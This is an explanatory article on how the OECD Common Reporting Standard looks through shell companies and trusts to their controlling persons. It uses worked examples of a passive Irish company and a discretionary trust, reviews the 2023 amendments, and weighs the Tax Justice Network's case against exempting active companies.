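# Looking through shell companies and trusts to their owners under the Common Reporting Standard

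## Why the standard looks behind the name on an account

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is an international set of rules for finding money that people keep in foreign banks and leave off their tax returns. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in 2014. Banks and similar firms identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their accounts once a year, and governments exchange the reports. If the customer is a company or trust with no real business of its own, the bank must usually also identify the people behind it. This is called look-through, and most of the problems with the standard arise at this step.

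A similar difficulty has since appeared in the market for compute, the processing power of advanced chips. Providers sometimes rent compute to a reseller, who rents it to others. The provider then knows the reseller's name and perhaps nothing about the end user.

People can legally hold accounts abroad, but it is illegal to leave the taxable income from them off a tax return. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) recounts that before the CRS, a tax authority generally had to ask the other country for information about a resident's foreign account, and had to show grounds for suspicion first. This was hard to do if the authority didn't know the account existed. Parrinello, writing for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimates that more than 90% of offshore wealth escaped the tax authorities before the reforms.

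### One report, from bank to tax office

Suppose a woman who lives and pays tax in Spain opens a securities account with a bank in Mauritius. When opening it, she signs a self-certification, a statement of where she is resident for tax. The bank checks that the statement is reasonable and, because she listed Spain, marks the account as reportable.

The bank records the account balance on 31 December 2026 and reports the account to the Mauritian tax authority during 2027. The Government of Mauritius' *Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which write the OECD's revised text into Mauritian law, list what the report contains: her name, address, tax number and date of birth, the account number, the name of the bank, the year-end balance, the year's interest, dividends and other income, and the gross proceeds of any securities the bank sold for her. Since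 the revision, the bank also reports whether her self-certification is valid and whether the account is joint.

The Mauritian authority then sends the record to its Spanish counterpart. The model agreement in the OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014) gives governments nine months from the end of the year to do this, so the Spanish tax agency should have the record by the end of September 2027. It can then compare the figures with her tax return. Neither the bank nor the Mauritian authority has to judge whether she owes tax in Spain.

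The record includes the account balance because some people willingly pay tax on the interest but hide the capital, which may itself be income they never declared. A report of the interest alone would miss them.

All of this depends on a fact that the bank establishes at the very beginning, namely who its customer is and where she lives.

### The legal holder and the person who benefits

If the same account is in the name of a British Virgin Islands company whose only shareholder is the same woman, the company is the legal holder of the account and owns the securities in it. She is the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the money and benefits from it. A trust divides ownership further. The trustee holds title to the assets but must use them for the beneficiaries, and the person who put the money in may keep some influence over it. Such companies and trusts have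 many ordinary uses, and their existence does not prove tax evasion.

But a reporting rule that covered only individuals would miss her, because the bank's customer is a company resident outside Spain. The bank could truthfully report that it had no Spanish individual as a customer. The European Union's Savings Directive, which applied from 2005, had this weakness. It covered interest that banks paid to individuals resident in another member state, but generally not interest paid to companies, so an owner could avoid it by holding the account through a company, without moving the money.

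The CRS is designed to counter this kind of avoidance. The OECD says in the introduction to the standard that reporting must "limit the opportunities for taxpayers to circumvent reporting by using interposed legal entities", and that banks must therefore look through shell companies and trusts. In the example, the bank reports both the company and the woman as its controlling person, the CRS term for the natural person who owns or otherwise controls an entity. Her record goes to Spain as before.

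Under the OECD's commentary on the standard, if two people control such a company, the bank attributes the entire balance to each of them, whatever their shares. Statistics that simply add up the reports can therefore count the same money twice.

### From an American law to 116 jurisdictions

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) was modeled on an American law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, under which foreign financial institutions report the accounts of American taxpayers. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom negotiated a standard agreement with the United States for running FATCA through governments, then announced that they would build a similar exchange among themselves. The finance ministers of the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed automatic exchange in April 2013. The OECD completed the text of the CRS by February 2014 and published it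 with a full commentary that July.

The CRS left out two features of the American system. It goes by tax residence, whereas the United States taxes by citizenship, and it has no equivalent of the withholding tax that enforces FATCA. The United States kept its own system and never joined the CRS.

The Global Forum, the international body that monitors the standard, asked all its members except developing countries without a financial centre to begin exchanging information in 2017 or 2018, according to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*. The first exchanges took place in 2017.

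According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025), 116 jurisdictions, including places such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands that take part in their own right, had begun exchanging account information by December 2025, and 13 more had committed to do so by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost EUR 13 trillion, only a little above the EUR 12.6 trillion that Parrinello gives for 2022. Those were still the current totals in October 2026, when Dnews, in *Πιτσιλής* (2026), reported on a Global Forum meeting in Athens. By then, about 80 jurisdictions had signed up to the revised standard, whose exchanges generally start in 2027.

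A jurisdiction's membership is a poor guide to how well it applies the standard. By the end of 2025, the Global Forum had reviewed the practice of 108 jurisdictions. It rated 68 "on track", 19 partially compliant, and 21 non-compliant because their frameworks had fundamental gaps.

### Sorting the entities

Banks do not look through every company to its owners. A car maker with a foreign account has thousands of shareholders, and reporting their names would serve little purpose. So the bank first classifies each entity, and the classification determines whose names it reports.

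1. **Is the entity a financial institution?** If so, its bank neither reports it nor looks behind it. The institution has to report its own account holders instead. There is one exception, for certain investment entities outside the participating jurisdictions, which the bank treats as passive.
2. **If not, is it an active entity?** An active entity draws less than half of its income from passive sources such as interest, dividends and rents, and less than half of its assets produce such income or exist to produce it. Some other entities count as active because they fall into a listed category, such as government bodies. The bank reports an active entity itself if it is tax-resident in a reportable country (companies listed on a stock exchange are exempt), but it does not report the owners.
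3. **Everything else is a passive entity.** The bank reports the entity on the same terms and, in addition, every controlling person who is tax-resident in a reportable country.

The argument for exempting active companies is that a business with premises and employees is hard to move abroad for tax reasons, as Parrinello notes. This argument seems sound for a real factory but is weaker for a company whose owner merely describes it as one.

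The first question in the list matters more, because a "yes" ends the bank's inquiry. Financial institutions are firms that take deposits, firms that hold securities for others, certain insurers, and investment entities. The last category is much broader than its name suggests. The definitions in Section VIII of the CRS divide it into two kinds, which practitioners call type A and type B.

A type A entity primarily conducts, as a business and for customers, one or more of these activities:

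- trading in money market instruments, foreign exchange, transferable securities, commodity futures, or exchange, interest rate and index instruments;
- managing portfolios, individual or collective;
- otherwise investing, administering or managing financial assets, money or (since the revision) crypto-assets on behalf of other people.

"Primarily" means that the activities bring in at least 50% of the entity's gross income over the three years ending on 31 December before the year of the test, or over its whole life if that is shorter.

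A type B entity does not need customers. Its gross income must come primarily, by the same 50% measure, from investing, reinvesting or trading in financial assets or crypto-assets. It must also have a manager that is itself a deposit-taker, a custodian, a covered insurer or a type A investment entity.

Under HMRC's *IEIM400770*, a page of the UK tax authority's manual, the manager must have discretionary authority over at least part of the entity's assets, meaning that it can make decisions about them on its own. If several people and firms share the management, only one of them needs to be a financial institution. In an example from another page, HMRC's *IEIM400780*, a law firm owns a company that acts as trustee for the firm's clients and charges them nothing. The trustee company is still a type A entity, because the law firm charges for its services, and a family trust it manages therefore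 becomes an investment entity. A fund whose income comes from buildings is not an investment entity, even under professional management, because real property is not a financial asset.

Two companies with identical portfolios of shares and one owner each can be treated differently under the standard. If the owner picks the shares personally, the company is passive and its bank reports the owner. If the owner has given a portfolio manager discretion over some of the shares, the company is a type B investment entity and its bank reports nobody. In principle the second company's owner is still reported, because shares in an investment entity count as financial accounts and the entity must report whoever holds them. But the duty to report has passed from a bank to a company that the owner may control. Prosecutors and Senate investigators later found this arrangement, under FATCA, in the affairs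 of the American software executive Robert Brockman.

The exception in the first step covers the worst case, a type B entity in a country outside the CRS. Such an entity has no local authority to report to, so its bank in a participating jurisdiction has to treat it as passive and look through it. The BVI International Tax Authority's *Entity Self Certification Form* (2020) requires an entity that ticks the box for this category to name its controlling persons, in a field marked "must not be left blank".

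### Who declares the class, and who counts as an owner

That form is a self-certification, like the one the woman in the example signed, except that an entity declares its class as well as its tax residence. For every new entity account, the bank must determine the entity's class and, if the entity is passive, where its controlling persons are resident. For accounts that existed before a jurisdiction adopted the CRS, the bank can often rely on information it already has on file, and the jurisdiction may let it skip entity accounts below USD 250,000.

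The bank does not have to accept the class an entity declares on its form, and its staff must check that class against what they know of the entity's income and business. But the customer declares the class first, and Parrinello points out that the bank has reasons to accept it, since treating a company as active means less work and helps keep the client. The rules alone do not show how often banks accept a wrong class, which is an empirical question.

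The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) relies on anti-money-laundering standards to determine who controls a passive entity. It defines controlling persons as the natural persons who exercise control over an entity, and requires that term to be read in line with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Banks in most of the world already identify the people behind their corporate customers to comply with those standards. The OECD's amended commentary confirms that a bank's anti-money-laundering procedures govern both who the controlling persons are and the role in which each has control. Since the revision, the bank also reports that role, so a tax inspector can tell an owner from a trustee, for example.

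The standard relies on the bank's anti-money-laundering checks to identify owners, so the bank needs no second investigation. That is probably a good part of why so many governments could adopt the standard so quickly. But the tax report also inherits any flaws in those checks. Their tests, including the size of shareholding at which a person counts as an owner, come from rules for spotting criminal money. A minority shareholder may matter very little for that purpose and still owe a lot of tax. And if the bank's file lists a stand-in as the owner, the report sent abroad names the stand-in.

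## An account held by a shell company

Larkfield Ltd is an invented company, tax-resident in Ireland. It has no employees, and its only business is holding bonds and shares. In March 2026 it opens a securities account at a bank in Mauritius. On 31 December the account is worth $2 million and has earned $70,000 in interest and dividends. Ana, who lives in Spain, owns 40% of Larkfield's shares. Bernd, who lives in Germany, owns 35%, Clara in Brazil owns 15% and Daichi in Japan owns 10%. Assume Mauritius exchanges account data with all five countries.

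To know what to report, the bank first has to work out whether Larkfield is a financial institution, whether it is active or passive, who controls it and where those people are resident for tax. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014) contains the legal text of these steps. EU countries follow nearly the same wording under the Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2011/16/EU* (2011), which the Council extended to bank accounts in 2014.

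### Is the company a financial institution?

Larkfield takes no deposits and sells no insurance. It is not a custodian either, because a custodian must earn at least 20% of its gross income from holding financial assets for other people and from related services, and Larkfield holds only its own. The only remaining category is investment entity. All of Larkfield's income comes from financial assets, so it meets half of the type B definition. It does not meet the other half, which requires an outside financial firm to have discretion over some of the assets, because the four owners choose the investments themselves.

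Under the commentary in the OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (June 2023), neither a broker who only gives non-binding advice nor a mutual fund in which the company invests manages the company. Larkfield can therefore pay for research or buy fund units and remain a non-financial entity. If the owners gave a portfolio manager authority to trade for them, the bank's inquiry would end here.

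### Is it active or passive?

A company qualifies as active based on its income and assets only if, in the preceding calendar year, less than 50% of its income **and** less than 50% of its assets were passive. Many companies would be classified differently if they had to pass only one of these tests. Larkfield fails both, but a family bakery with $900,000 in sales and $60,000 in dividends passes the income test, because only about 6% of its income is passive. If its shop and ovens are worth $1 million and it holds $5 million of past profits in shares, 83% of its assets are passive, so the company is passive. An income test alone would class it as active, and the bank would never ask who owned the $5 million.

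A trading company can also become passive after one bad year. If a haulage firm with $3 million of lorries and $1 million of shares takes in $100,000 from haulage and makes a $400,000 gain on its shares, a quarter of its assets are passive but 80% of its income is, so it is passive for the following year. This test covers a single year of income, while the investment entity test covers up to three, so a company near the threshold can change class quite often.

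Each country's own rules define passive income. The OECD commentary gives the usual list: dividends, interest, rents, royalties, annuities, net gains on financial assets and foreign currency, swap income and payouts from certain insurance contracts. Rents and royalties do not count if they come from an active business run at least partly by the company's own employees. Rent from a block of flats may therefore be active income if the company employs people to let and maintain them, but it is passive if the company leaves that work to an agent.

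Assets count at fair market value or book value, whichever the balance sheet shows. A company might own a factory worth $3 million and a share portfolio that cost $2 million and is now worth $6 million. The portfolio makes up 40% of the assets at cost and 67% at market value, so the company's accounting policy may determine whether its bank looks for the owners.

There are also ways to be active that have nothing to do with these percentages. The CRS lists:

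- companies that trade regularly on a stock exchange, and their affiliates;
- governments, international organisations, central banks and entities they wholly own;
- holding companies of non-financial groups;
- start-ups that are investing in order to run a non-financial business, for their first 24 months;
- companies in liquidation or reorganisation that were not financial institutions in the past five years;
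- treasury centres, which handle finance for the other companies in a non-financial group;
- non-profit organisations that meet a set of conditions, such as having no owners with a claim on the income.

Larkfield does not qualify for the holding company category, though its owners could reasonably describe it as a holding company. The category excludes investment funds and any vehicle that, like Larkfield, buys into companies in order to hold the stakes as investments. To qualify, a company must also devote at least 80% of its activities to holding shares in, or providing finance and services to, subsidiaries with non-financial businesses. Other active work can make up a shortfall. In the OECD's example, a company that is 60% holding company and 40% distribution centre for its group still qualifies. The OECD defines "subsidiary" loosely enough to include any company in which the holder owns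 some of the stock, so without the exclusion, a portfolio of shares in car makers might qualify.

The bank usually learns the class from Larkfield's self-certification. It can also rely on its own files or on public sources, such as the standard industry codes mentioned in HMRC's *Due Diligence* guidance. If the bank cannot reasonably establish that a company is active or a financial institution, it must presume that the company is passive. A customer who leaves the box blank therefore gets more scrutiny. The bank has a harder time with a customer who gives the wrong class and a plausible explanation for it.

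### Who controls it?

The OECD's commentary sets out an order of tests for companies (trusts have different ones):

1. The bank looks for the people who ultimately have a controlling ownership interest, usually by means of a percentage.
2. If nobody controls the company through ownership, it looks for anyone who controls it by other means, such as a shareholder agreement.
3. If it finds nobody that way either, it names the senior managing official, typically the chief executive.

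The commentary refers to people who own "more than a certain percentage" and gives 25% only as an example. The threshold comes from the anti-money-laundering rules that the bank follows. The St. Kitts and Nevis Inland Revenue Department's *Guidance on Controlling Persons* (2026) uses "25% or more". If four people each own exactly 25% of a company, all four are controlling persons under that wording, but none would be if the threshold were more than 25%.

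Larkfield does not have this problem, because Ana and Bernd are above the threshold under either wording and Clara and Daichi are below it. But suppose the shareholder agreement gave Clara a veto over every investment. Under the OECD's sequence of tests, the bank looks at other means of control only if nobody controls the company through ownership, so it could stop at Ana and Bernd. The St. Kitts guidance lists veto rights alongside ownership, with only the managing official as a fallback, so a bank in Nevis would probably have to add Clara.

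The bank must keep looking until it reaches natural persons. The St. Kitts authority reminds its banks that they cannot stop at a nominee shareholder, who holds shares on someone else's behalf. As an exception, if a company listed on a stock exchange controls the account holder, the bank does not have to look for the people behind that company when disclosure rules already make its ownership adequately transparent.

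### Where do they live?

The bank may know from its anti-money-laundering file that Ana has an address in Madrid. That is not enough for a new company account, because under HMRC's guidance the bank can establish a controlling person's tax residence only through a self-certification. The sample form in *Guidance for Financial Institutions Requesting the Form*, a template from February 2016, has fields for a name, home address, date of birth and every country of tax residence, with a tax number for each.

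Ana does not have to sign the certification herself. The CRS also accepts one from the account holder, so a director of Larkfield can declare where Ana and Bernd live. This saves the bank from tracking down shareholders abroad, but all its evidence of an owner's residence can then come from the company that owner controls.

The bank must still check the statement against what it knows, and cannot rely on it if a reasonably prudent person would question it. The OECD's 2023 commentary gives examples of grounds for doubt, such as a missing tax number, if the country issues numbers to all its residents, or residence in a country that sells residence rights or citizenship to investors under a scheme the OECD regards as high-risk. If the scheme raises doubts, the bank should take further steps, such as asking the owner whether she has residence rights elsewhere, whether she spent more than 90 days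 in another country in the past year and where she filed her tax returns.

### Who receives what

The bank now reports the account to the Mauritian tax authority, which passes the records on.

| Account holder or owner | Share of Larkfield | Value of that share | Country that receives a record | Balance in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Ltd | – | – | Ireland | $2,000,000 |
| Ana | 40% | $800,000 | Spain | $2,000,000 |
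| Bernd | 35% | $700,000 | Germany | $2,000,000 |
| Clara | 15% | $300,000 | none | – |
| Daichi | 10% | $200,000 | none | – |

Larkfield appears in its own right because it is resident in a reportable country. The records for Ana and Bernd also include Larkfield's name, address and tax number, so the Spanish and German authorities can see which company links each person to the account. Each record shows the full balance and the full $70,000 of income.

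The bank does not report the owners' percentages, so a Spanish tax inspector who learns that Ana controls a company with a $2 million account in Mauritius has to ask her how much of it is hers. She may not owe tax on any of the $70,000 this year, since shareholders generally pay tax when a company distributes its profits. Many countries, however, tax the owners of controlled foreign companies sooner.

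The full-balance rule spares the bank from working out what each owner is entitled to, which can be hard when there are share classes and side agreements. The bank does not deduct debts either. If Larkfield had borrowed $1.5 million against its portfolio, the records would still show $2 million.

If Larkfield closes the account in November, however, the bank reports the closure and the year's income but need not report the balance before or at closure. Countries whose banks already report average balances may keep that method, which better reflects an account that the holder emptied before the end of the year.

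The threshold excludes Clara and Daichi, who own a quarter of Larkfield between them, so neither Brazil nor Japan receives any information. No one has lied or filled in a form wrongly.

### Changing the ownership

If Larkfield instead has five owners with 20% each, none has a controlling ownership interest at the 25% level, so the bank looks for control by other means. If an agreement lets one of the five appoint the directors, the bank reports that person. Otherwise it reports the senior managing official, say a hired director called Eoin who lives in Dublin. Ireland then receives records that link both Larkfield and Eoin to $2 million, although Eoin owns none of it. Each of the five owners has a stake worth $400,000, and their tax authorities receive nothing.

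If Eoin had lived in Mauritius, the only record would be Larkfield's, because the CRS covers foreign tax residents and he would have been a local one.

When there is a chain of companies, the bank multiplies the stakes along it. Suppose Bernd owns half of Larkfield directly and a Portuguese company owns the other half. Ana owns 60% of the Portuguese company and her friend Rui owns 40%. Ana's indirect stake in Larkfield is 60% of 50%, or 30%, so the bank reports her along with Bernd. Rui's is 40% of 50%, or 20%, so the bank doesn't report him, even though his share of the account is worth $400,000.

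Another possible method is to count the votes Ana controls. She controls the Portuguese company, so she can decide how it votes its 50% of Larkfield. Both methods identify Ana as a controlling person here. But if the Portuguese company held only 30% of Larkfield, multiplying would give Ana 18% and counting votes would give her 30%. The OECD's commentary refers to who "ultimately" has a controlling interest but gives no formula, so the method has to come from the bank's anti-money-laundering rules. The St. Kitts guidance counts indirect holdings of shares or voting rights, which could support either method.

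### Changing the business

Suppose instead that Larkfield has its four original owners but imports machine tools and has staff, a warehouse and $2 million in the bank. It is now active, so the bank reports Larkfield to Ireland and has no duty to ask where Ana and Bernd live. This produces one record instead of three, and it goes to a country where no owner lives.

If this trading company were resident in Mauritius, the account would drop out of the exchange, because the holder would be local to the bank and the bank does not look behind an active company. If the company were passive, the bank would still look through it to Ana and Bernd, since what matters for them is their own residence. The company must be active to keep its owners out of the reports, whether it is resident in Mauritius or abroad, but its own name stays out only if it is resident in Mauritius.

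The class also applies to the company as a whole, not to each account. If the importer has $2.6 million in inventory and premises and $2.4 million in shares, the shares are 48% of its assets, and the company is active as long as the machine tools bring in most of its income. It can keep the shares in a separate account in Mauritius that has no connection with machine tools. The bank will treat that account like any other account of an active company, although on its own it looks just like Larkfield's original portfolio.

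### Accounts that are older than the standard

When each country adopted the CRS, its banks already had company accounts, often with little information on file. The OECD set lighter rules for these accounts.

| Balance of the old company account | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Not more than $250,000 | Nothing until the balance is above $250,000 at the end of a later year, if the country and the bank both use this option |
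| More than $250,000 but not more than $1 million | Classify the company and identify its controlling persons; the bank may take their residence from its anti-money-laundering files |
| More than $1 million | The same, but the bank must ask for a self-certification of each controlling person's residence |

The OECD commentary justifies the lower threshold on the ground that checking a company takes a bank more work than checking an individual. New accounts have no such threshold, because a bank can easily ask for a form when a customer opens the account. To see whether an old account is over a limit, the bank adds up the company's balances with it and its affiliates, but only those that its computer systems link.

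The less well-known $1 million threshold can excuse a bank from reporting a company's controlling persons. The St. Kitts guidance reproduces an OECD answer about a bank that holds only these people's names, because anti-money-laundering rules did not require it to collect more. The bank cannot tell from the names where they live, so it does not have to report them if the account is under $1 million.

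Owners can go unreported even when the account is above $1 million. If the bank asks for the self-certification and never gets it, it relies on signs of foreign residence in its records, such as a foreign address or telephone number. If it finds none, it need do nothing further until circumstances change. So for an old account, the bank must presume that a company that does not reveal its class is passive and look through it to its owners, but an owner who does not reveal a country of residence may still escape reporting.

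If Larkfield had opened its account in, say, 2010, its $2 million would put it in the top tier. The bank would have to ask about Ana and Bernd, and what it reported would then depend on whether they answered or whether its file linked them to Spain or Germany.

### What the 2023 amendments add

The OECD amended the CRS in 2023, and its *Tax Transparency Resource Centre* lists a consolidated text from June 2025. Jurisdictions began to apply the changes in 2026. In Jersey, for instance, they took effect on 1 January, according to Revenue Jersey's *The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) Technical guidance notes* (2026).

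The amended standard's most useful addition for company accounts is making the role of each controlling person a standard part of the report. The 2016 sample form already had thirteen boxes for the role, three of them for companies: control by ownership, control by other means and senior managing official. But according to the notes to that form, some countries did not require banks to report the role, and banks in some places might not have had the legal right to collect it.

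If someone has more than one role in a company, the bank reports only the highest in the order of tests. In the OECD's example, someone who owns 51% of a company and also runs it is reported only as an owner. When Larkfield has five equal owners, the change is an improvement for Eoin, because the Irish authority can now see that he is recorded as a managing official and probably has no stake in the money. The label also shows that the bank found no controlling owner. But this information goes to Ireland, where Eoin lives, and Spain still has no record that would make it ask about Ana.

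The bank has to report a role only if its anti-money-laundering procedures require it to identify that role. For accounts open before 31 December 2025, banks can also put off reporting roles until 2028 if they do not have the data in electronic form, according to Rosemont's *OECD CRS 2026*, a summary by an advisory firm.

The bank must also report whether it holds a valid self-certification for each reportable account holder and each reportable controlling person. A tax authority that receives Ana's record can now tell whether her Spanish residence comes from a signed declaration or from the bank's own files, which could help it decide which records to trust first. The data could also expose banks that regularly report customers without the required forms, if the authorities on both sides use it that way.

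Several smaller changes bear on the same evidence:

- The report shows whether an account is new or dates from before the CRS, so the authority knows which set of rules the bank applied.
- In the limited cases where a bank cannot get and check a self-certification on the day it opens an account, it has to do so as quickly as feasible, and within 90 days at most.
- If the form is still missing when the report is due, the bank temporarily applies the rules for old accounts, with their weaker fallback on residence.
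- People and companies that are resident in two countries have to declare both. Previously they could use the tie-breaker in a tax treaty to declare only one.
- Banks that lack a tax number or date of birth for an old account have to try again whenever they update the customer's anti-money-laundering file.

These rules need enforcement to have much effect, and some of the penalties are small. A Jersey institution that fails to obtain and validate a self-certification when it opens an account faces a fixed penalty of £300, plus up to £60 a day if it then makes no effort to correct the failure. That is a weak incentive by itself for a $2 million account, though a bank may worry more about its regulator than about the fine.

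### Should active companies stay exempt?

None of the amendments changes the active-company exemption. The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, wants the OECD to remove it. Writing for the network, Knobel argues in *Beneficial ownership transparency* that banks should already know who owns their active corporate customers, because anti-money-laundering rules apply to those companies too, so he finds it unclear why the OECD exempted them.

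Knobel illustrates the effect with four British companies whose owners all live in Germany. Two of the companies bank in the United States, which does not send other countries any information on the people behind a company. The other two bank in Switzerland. Paul owns one of these, a passive company, and Liz owns the other, an active company. Germany receives information only about Paul. The Swiss bank's report on Liz's company goes to Britain, where the company is resident.

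He suggests that the exemption may exist because businesses pressed for an easier standard, or because the OECD thought that evasion was mainly a problem of passive companies, since active ones pay tax on their own profits. Parrinello's point that a working business is hard to move abroad for tax reasons supports the second explanation. The exemption also spares tax authorities many misleading records. If banks looked through every trading company, authorities would receive the full balance of a factory's payroll account under the name of each large shareholder, which would make the useful records harder to find.

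I think, on balance, that the exemption is sensible for a payroll account and hard to defend for an investment account. 

The importer's $2.4 million of shares is no harder to move than Larkfield's portfolio, and the machine tools have nothing to do with it.

Knobel probably underestimates the cost of ending the exemption. An anti-money-laundering file may hold an owner's name without a tax number or a declaration of tax residence, as the OECD's answer about old accounts shows. Banks would have to collect these for the owners of every trading company with an account. But they already do this for passive companies, and they would not have to search for the owners again.

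As long as the exemption remains, he suggests that governments work around it by combining two sets of data they already have. Britain has a public register of the people who control British companies and receives reports on those companies' foreign accounts. It could match the two, find that Liz controls a company with a Swiss account, and tell Germany. Germany could do the same for British owners of German companies. Without such an arrangement, Germany could look up Liz in the British register and ask Britain about her company's accounts, but Britain might refuse because the rules on exchange by request prohibit "fishing expeditions", or searches without specific grounds.

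EU banks must already tell the national ownership register when its entry for a customer differs from their own file. Knobel proposes that they report at the same time whether they class the company as active or passive. Tax authorities would then know which companies' owners were missing from the CRS reports and could limit their requests to those companies.

The matching works only if the company's home country records its owners. Uruguay, in Knobel's example, has a register but keeps it closed to the public, so Germany would need an agreement with Uruguay to learn about Germans who own companies there. The matching would also miss an active company that banks in its own jurisdiction unless the government there checked domestic accounts too, since no foreign bank reports those accounts.

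## An account held by a trust

Every test the bank applied to Larkfield started from its shareholders, and a trust has none. The settlor puts property into the trust, and the trustee must look after it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. The settlor may also appoint a protector, who supervises the trustee and may have to approve payments. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Information in Tax Matters* (2018), a handbook for governments that apply the CRS, describes a trust as a relationship between these people, with no legal personality of its own. The CRS nevertheless treats a trust as an entity, so it has a class, as a company does.

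The Alder Trust is an invented example. In January 2026 Farah, who lives in France, transfers $5 million of shares and bonds to its trustee, who keeps them in an account at a bank in Mauritius. The protector, Goran, lives in Croatia. The beneficiaries are Hanne in Norway and Ivo in Portugal, and the trustee decides whether, when and how much to pay each of them. During the year the portfolio earns $150,000 in interest and dividends. The trustee sells nothing, pays Hanne $100,000 and pays Ivo nothing. On 31 December the account is worth $5 million. Assume again that all the countries exchange account data.

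The bank would get no useful answer if it asked who owned more than 25% of the Alder Trust. The trustee has title to all of the assets but may not spend them on himself, and Farah has given them away. Hanne and Ivo own no percentage of the $5 million because they are discretionary beneficiaries, with no right to any particular sum. If the trustee refuses a request from them, they can go to court only to make him consider it. Hanne would be a mandatory beneficiary, and could sue for the money, if the trust's terms promised her $50,000 a year.

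### Everyone with a role counts

For trusts, the CRS uses a list of roles instead of percentages. The controlling persons are the settlor, the trustee, the protector if there is one, the beneficiaries, and any other natural person who has ultimate effective control over the trust. The bank does not have to find out whether people in the listed roles have control in practice. Farah is a controlling person even if she cannot revoke the trust or take the money back, and so is Goran even if he has never refused to approve a payment.

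A test of actual control would be easy to defeat. Farah could sign a deed that left her no powers and choose a trustee who always did as she asked, and the bank would have only the deed as evidence. If the rule instead lists who counts as a controlling person, the bank mainly needs their names.

The drawback is that the reports include people with no claim to the money. In JD Supra's *The OECD Issues an Updated CRS Implementation Handbook*, practitioners object to the reporting of trustees in particular as extraneous and out of line with anti-money-laundering rules. They seem to be wrong about the rules, because an FATF note lists trustees among the beneficial owners of a trust. But they have a point that the information can be extraneous. If a retired accountant is the trustee of ten family trusts, each with $5 million in a foreign bank, his tax authority may receive ten records linking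 him to $50 million, none of which is his.

Each record now includes the person's role, which helps here. For a trust, the OECD requires the record to show every role that anti-money-laundering procedures require the bank to identify, not only the highest. If Farah were a beneficiary as well as the settlor, her record would show both roles.

A company can also have one of these roles. If Farah had put the money in through a company she owned, the company would be the settlor, and the bank would have to look through it to her. According to the OECD's *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the bank has to do this every year, not only in the year the company provided the money.

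Ownership percentages matter again here, because the ordinary ownership test applies to the company. If five cousins each owned 20% of the company that settled the trust, the bank might report a hired director instead of them, as it did with Larkfield's five equal owners.

When a trust owns shares in the company that holds the account, the size of its stake also matters. In an example from the OECD's handbook, one trust owns 80% of such a company and another owns 20%. The bank reports the people behind the first trust but does not look behind the second. Anyone with a role in a trust, however small, therefore counts, but only if the trust has a large enough stake in the company.

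Some trust deeds describe the beneficiaries as a class, such as "the grandchildren of A", instead of naming them. The bank has to review the account when a grandchild receives a payment or intends to exercise a vested right to the trust's property, but it does not have to trace every grandchild.

The list does not help if the deed names the wrong settlor. The Tax Justice Network's *No, the proposals are not enough* (2022), a response to a FATF consultation on trusts, distinguishes the legal settlor, a nominee whose name appears on the deed, from the economic settlor, who owned the assets. The group wanted the definition of a trust's beneficial owners to cover both. If a clerk in a law office had signed the Alder Trust's deed as settlor and Farah had supplied the money, the bank might report the clerk. Farah could still count as a person with ultimate effective control, but the bank would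 have to establish that she had control, the kind of inquiry the list otherwise avoids.

### The bank or the trust

Whether the bank reports any of these people depends on the trust's class. A trust can be active, for instance if it is a regulated charity or runs a trading business, but the OECD thinks this is less common. Most trusts are either passive entities or financial institutions.

Suppose the trustee is Jonas, a friend of Farah's who lives in Jersey and picks the investments himself. The trust's income comes from financial assets, but no financial institution manages them, because Jonas is an individual and only an entity can be a financial institution. The trust is therefore passive, so the bank in Mauritius looks through it and reports the controlling persons.

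If the trustee is a professional trust company in Jersey that earns its fees by managing clients' investments, the company is a type A investment entity. Because it manages the Alder Trust, the trust is a type B investment entity. The bank in Mauritius then reports nobody. The trust has to report instead, and it does so in Jersey because a trust is resident where its trustee is.

A trust has no depositors or customers, so the CRS treats the interests of the people connected to it as accounts. The account holders are the settlor, the beneficiaries and anyone with ultimate effective control, a group that always includes the trustee and the protector. The OECD confirmed in its 2025 answers that a protector counts whether or not he has effective control. The trust collects self-certifications from these people much as a bank would, and gives each of them an identifying number because they have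 no account numbers.

The trust's classification could also change while Jonas remained the trustee. If he let a portfolio manager trade some of the bonds, the duty to report would pass from the bank to the trust. In practice the duty would fall on Jonas, who may never have heard of the CRS. Some countries let institutions hire a service provider to do the reporting, but the trust would remain responsible.

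If the professional trust company were in a country outside the CRS, the usual exception would apply, so the bank in Mauritius would look through the trust.

### The same trust reported both ways

The amounts below follow the tables in the handbook's chapter on trusts. The handbook dates from 2018, but the OECD still lists it beside the June 2025 text of the CRS.

| Person | Country | Passive trust with Jonas as trustee: reported by the bank in Mauritius | Financial institution with a professional trustee: reported in Jersey by the trust |
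|---|---|---|---|
| Farah, settlor | France | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | Value $5,000,000, payments $0 |
| Goran, protector | Croatia | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | Value $5,000,000, payments $0 |
| Hanne, beneficiary who received $100,000 | Norway | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | Value $0, payments $100,000 |
| Ivo, beneficiary who received nothing | Portugal | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | No record |
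| Trustee | Jersey | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | No record sent abroad |

When the trust is passive, the bank sends five records with the same figures, because the full-balance rule applies to trusts too. The balances add up to $25 million for an account worth $5 million. When the trust is a financial institution, the records cover three people and the values add up to $10 million.

For Hanne, the trust's record is much more useful than the bank's. The bank reports what the account earned but not what the trustee did with the money. Norway would learn that she has some connection to $5 million in Mauritius, and a tax inspector would have to ask her whether she received any of it. The record from Jersey shows the $100,000, which is probably the figure that matters most for her tax return. For Ivo, the bank's record is more useful, because Portugal learns about the trust from the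 bank and receives nothing from Jersey.

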